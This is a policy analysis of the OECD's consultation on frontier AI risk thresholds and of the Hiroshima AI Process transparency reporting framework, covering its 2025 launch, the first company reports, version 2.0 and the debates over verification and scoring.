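Karine Perset, head of the OECD's AI division, presented the survey at a two-hour session near Paris, three days before the summit opened. According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), the speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office, the UK AI Safety Institute and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, among others.

Much of the discussion concerned whether AI could set risk thresholds as older industries do. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for frontier AI, because the systems are new, change constantly and have many uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair answer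 to the objection about novelty but not to the one about many uses, since a reactor has one main purpose and its designers can list most of the ways it might fail.

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session, reports an "emerging consensus" on which risks to cover. Developers' frameworks tend to set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cybersecurity, and for AI systems acting autonomously. Some participants warned that the consensus could be groupthink. The session did not recommend a threshold or settle what should happen when a system crosses one. Schuett and colleagues published the full survey in August 2025, six months after the summit at which governments had hoped to consider proposals.

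### Has anyone adopted common thresholds?

No summit appears to have adopted common thresholds for severe AI risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) found that nobody had published a single, universally accepted set, and noted that this had been a goal in Seoul. The nearest equivalent is in the EU's AI Act, which applies across 27 countries and treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. This compute threshold triggers extra duties but does not define when the risk becomes severe. It was already in the Act when the OECD opened its consultation. The United States had a similar threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an executive order that has since been rescinded.

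Companies have set most of the specific thresholds, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes. At Seoul they promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Eight of the 20 companies that had signed by November 2025 had not yet done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The existing frameworks are hard to compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many developers measure the risk their model adds to a baseline, but choose different baselines. Two companies could therefore stay within their own limits while accepting quite different levels of risk.

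The OECD may have influenced some of these frameworks, since staff from Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the Paris session. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies that tied safeguards to capabilities before the consultation began. None of the records of the OECD's work shows that a company or government changed a threshold because of it.

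## The Hiroshima reporting framework launched in Paris

The Hiroshima reporting framework had a clear mandate from governments, unlike the work on risk thresholds. It followed from the G7's Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, and G7 leaders repeated their support in Apulia. The OECD produced a questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of their AI and publishes the answers online.

### Pilot and launch

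G7 officials oversaw a first draft of the framework, with advice from businesses, academics and civil society. The OECD then piloted it with 20 organisations in 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI systems. The pilot questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), followed the Code action by action and quoted the relevant passage above the questions. Participants completed it online and gave the OECD feedback.

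G7 members saw the results on 18 September. The changes they then planned suggest that participants had found the draft long and repetitive. The OECD was to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, streamline the text, build an easier online form and propose a brand for organisations that took part.

The OECD launched the finished framework with the French government at the OECD's headquarters on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The launch was part of the week of events around the summit rather than the summit itself.

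At the launch, the OECD promised that companies would "for the first time" provide comparable information on how they manage AI risks. Thirteen had already pledged to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank.

### How reporting works

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, as set out in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*:

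| Section | Questions | Actions in the Code | Example of a topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Testing a system before release |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Protecting unreleased models against theft |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Publishing test results and known limitations |
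| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Telling others about incidents |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | 7, 10 | Labelling or watermarking AI-made content |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Paying for safety research |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Supporting the UN's development goals |

The sections cover all 11 actions, but most actions don't have their own section. To check whether a company follows Action 1, on identifying and reducing risks, a reader has to gather the company's answers from three sections. The pilot's layout would have made this easier, though probably with more repetition.

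An organisation may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. It must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered everything and that its links work. It does not check the truth of the answers or the quality of the practices. "Not applicable" evidently counts as an answer, since several published reports use it repeatedly.

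The OECD publishes each report in full and lists the organisation under a "HAIP brand", which it describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can ask for supporting information, which it keeps private, and can delist an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. But because the Secretariat doesn't assess the substance of reports, it would probably learn of such a case only if a journalist, researcher or employee revealed it.

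### Two answers to one question

The questionnaire first asks how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic both filed their first reports on 15 April 2025, and their answers are very different.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company rates its models by capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The company also uses likelihood and impact to classify risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable. The report lists eight areas to which OpenAI pays particular attention, including help with biological attacks, privacy and misuse by other firms that build on its models.

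The whole answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one sentence directing the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

A reader of only the two answers learns a fair amount about OpenAI and almost nothing about Anthropic. The Hub may contain just as much, so the difference doesn't establish that Anthropic has a weaker system or discloses less overall. But Anthropic can edit the Hub at any time, so a reader today can't be sure of seeing the version the company was referring to in April 2025.

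OpenAI's answer doesn't show how much risk the company accepts either. It doesn't explain what a model must be able to do to count as "High", or how likely a harm must be before the company calls it unacceptable. Even if Anthropic had answered at the same length and in the same style, readers couldn't tell from the two answers which company accepts more risk.

Both companies answered "yes" to the questionnaire's only yes/no question, on whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. These answers are comparable, but they don't show how many reports either company studied or what it changed as a result.

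### The first 25 reports

All 13 companies kept their promise, although Amazon filed more than six months after the April deadline. The OECD lists 19 reports dated up to 23 April 2025, a twentieth dated May, and 25 in total by the end of the year. Studies of the first round therefore cover different numbers of reports.

The 25 organisations came from nine countries, including nine organisations from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although all three belong to the G7, which had commissioned the framework. Most were large companies, but they also included a Korean preparatory school and a very small German consultancy.

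Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in September 2025. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results, which include these:

- Large technology firms tend to concentrate on risks to society as a whole, and have more advanced ways of evaluating them.
- Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards.
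- Companies that serve consumers publish documents about their models, while companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts.
- Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few have adopted watermarks or other technical ways of marking AI-made content.
- Several participants found that preparing a report improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

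The OECD calls these insights preliminary and acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare. It had defined advanced AI broadly, so the participants ranged from developers of the largest models to small teams adapting existing ones.

Some of its conclusions go further than the evidence allows. The summary states that investment in AI safety is growing, but a first round of reports can't show a trend, and companies have an obvious reason to describe their efforts as expanding. The OECD (2025) also stated in a press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports show only that the developers described such steps, because the OECD had not checked whether they took them.

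*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough independent assessment. It is a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations, and draws on a review of the first 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion in the field, but this doesn't affect the review of the reports.

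Their results confirm the problem with the OpenAI and Anthropic answers. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers, six wrote as deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use), and the rest took a mixed or different approach. About a third relied heavily on links. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages; Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60.

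Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan to do. Many described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures showing how well they work. Companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, despite having more staff to write the answers. These shortcomings were partly due to the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something but not how.

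Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had filed reports, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. The funding is unlikely to explain the findings on vague answers, because they are unflattering to large developers.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized enterprises.

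There were good reasons to aim at smaller firms. Only six of the first 24 organisations to report had fewer than 250 employees. Bogen and colleagues found that small firms often lacked the staff to complete the questionnaire, and that firms using other companies' models could not answer questions about how those models were trained. The OECD also wants the framework to cover the many businesses that apply AI as well as the few that build large models.

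The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* differs from the original in several ways:

- Organisations state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy them, and labels show which questions suit which role.
- Tick-boxes replace many of the open questions, often with space for an explanation.
- New items cover AI agents, including the risks that arise when several agents interact.
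- Organisations can name tools from an OECD catalogue or suggest additions to it.
- A new open question asks who has the authority to deploy a model and what evidence they need first.

The new version is easier to complete but not obviously shorter. The first section now has six questions instead of eight, but they come with ten follow-up questions, some of them conditional. A small deployer can skip much of this, while a large developer may have more to fill in than before.

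Tick-boxes should make the reports easier to compare, though not necessarily more informative. A company can tick "Internal red teaming" (attacking its own system to find weaknesses) whether it has two testers or two hundred. Some options are also generous to developers. Under copyright "safeguards", a company can tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, which is closer to a legal argument for allowing training than to a measure that protects copyrighted work.

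Two additions to the framework come from the summits. The OECD now asks how organisations define the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable", and a footnote refers to the commitments that companies made in Seoul. Organisations without formal thresholds can describe how they make decisions instead. The OECD also added a tick-box on testing in under-represented languages, based on a company commitment from New Delhi. These additions give companies a regular occasion to report on promises they made at the summits.

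### Who has reported and who has not

When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, presumably all in the new format, since the earliest are dated 2 October. About 20 came from organisations on the list of pledges.

Sixteen of the 35 reports came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other 19 came from new organisations, bringing the total to 44. Ten of the newcomers are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so its government probably did much of the recruiting. No British or Italian organisation has reported yet. The newcomers include both large companies and small consultancies, and it is too early to tell whether the new version has solved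 the problem for smaller firms.

Nine organisations from the first round, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had not filed again. All nine had passed the 12-month limit by late November. The OECD still displayed their old reports, so it does not appear to enforce the limit strictly.

Meta and xAI are the most important American developers that have never reported. Meta is evidently willing to work with the OECD in other ways, since it sent a speaker to the organisation's session on risk thresholds in February 2025. The French company Mistral AI has not reported either, although it pledged in May 2026 to do so. Chinese developers cannot report, because China meets none of the three conditions for eligibility.

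The eligibility rules also exclude some countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 members of its Friends Group, a wider circle of supportive governments, whose organisations may be unable to report. They include Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Bogen and colleagues recommend admitting all of them, which would require little of the OECD.

### Should the reports be stricter?

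Companies face no penalty for staying out of the framework, and those that join can choose how much to reveal. Participants dislike the obvious remedy, which is to set minimum standards or score the reports. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with 11 reporting companies, seven Japanese and four American. Companies objected when the three researchers proposed ranking or scoring reports. In its own summary, the OECD relays the same objection, that ranking could penalise honesty and deter participation.

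This objection is self-interested, since it comes from the companies that would be scored, but it has some force. In a voluntary scheme, a company that admits to a weakness and gets a low score for it can leave or write more vaguely next time. But the present system also discourages detailed reporting. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a company with excellent practices gains little from describing them in detail if readers cannot distinguish its report from a weaker company's.

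Bogen and colleagues propose a milder remedy for the lack of verification. Organisations would state which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what they found. Readers would know which claims had been checked by someone outside the company, and the OECD would not have to judge anybody. They also suggest that governments take good reports into account when they buy or fund AI. This would give companies a stronger reason to take part, but governments would need a way to tell good reports from bad ones.

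The framework also overlaps with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that documents this work for EU regulators has to describe much of it again for the OECD, which states that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The OECD has responded by aligning its questions with other schemes. In version 2.0, for example, companies can tick the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a standard they use. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, supports the framework partly because it could make different countries' rules more compatible.

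The overlap also makes the reports harder to interpret. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the practices they reported may therefore exist because of EU law rather than the G7's Code or the OECD's questions.
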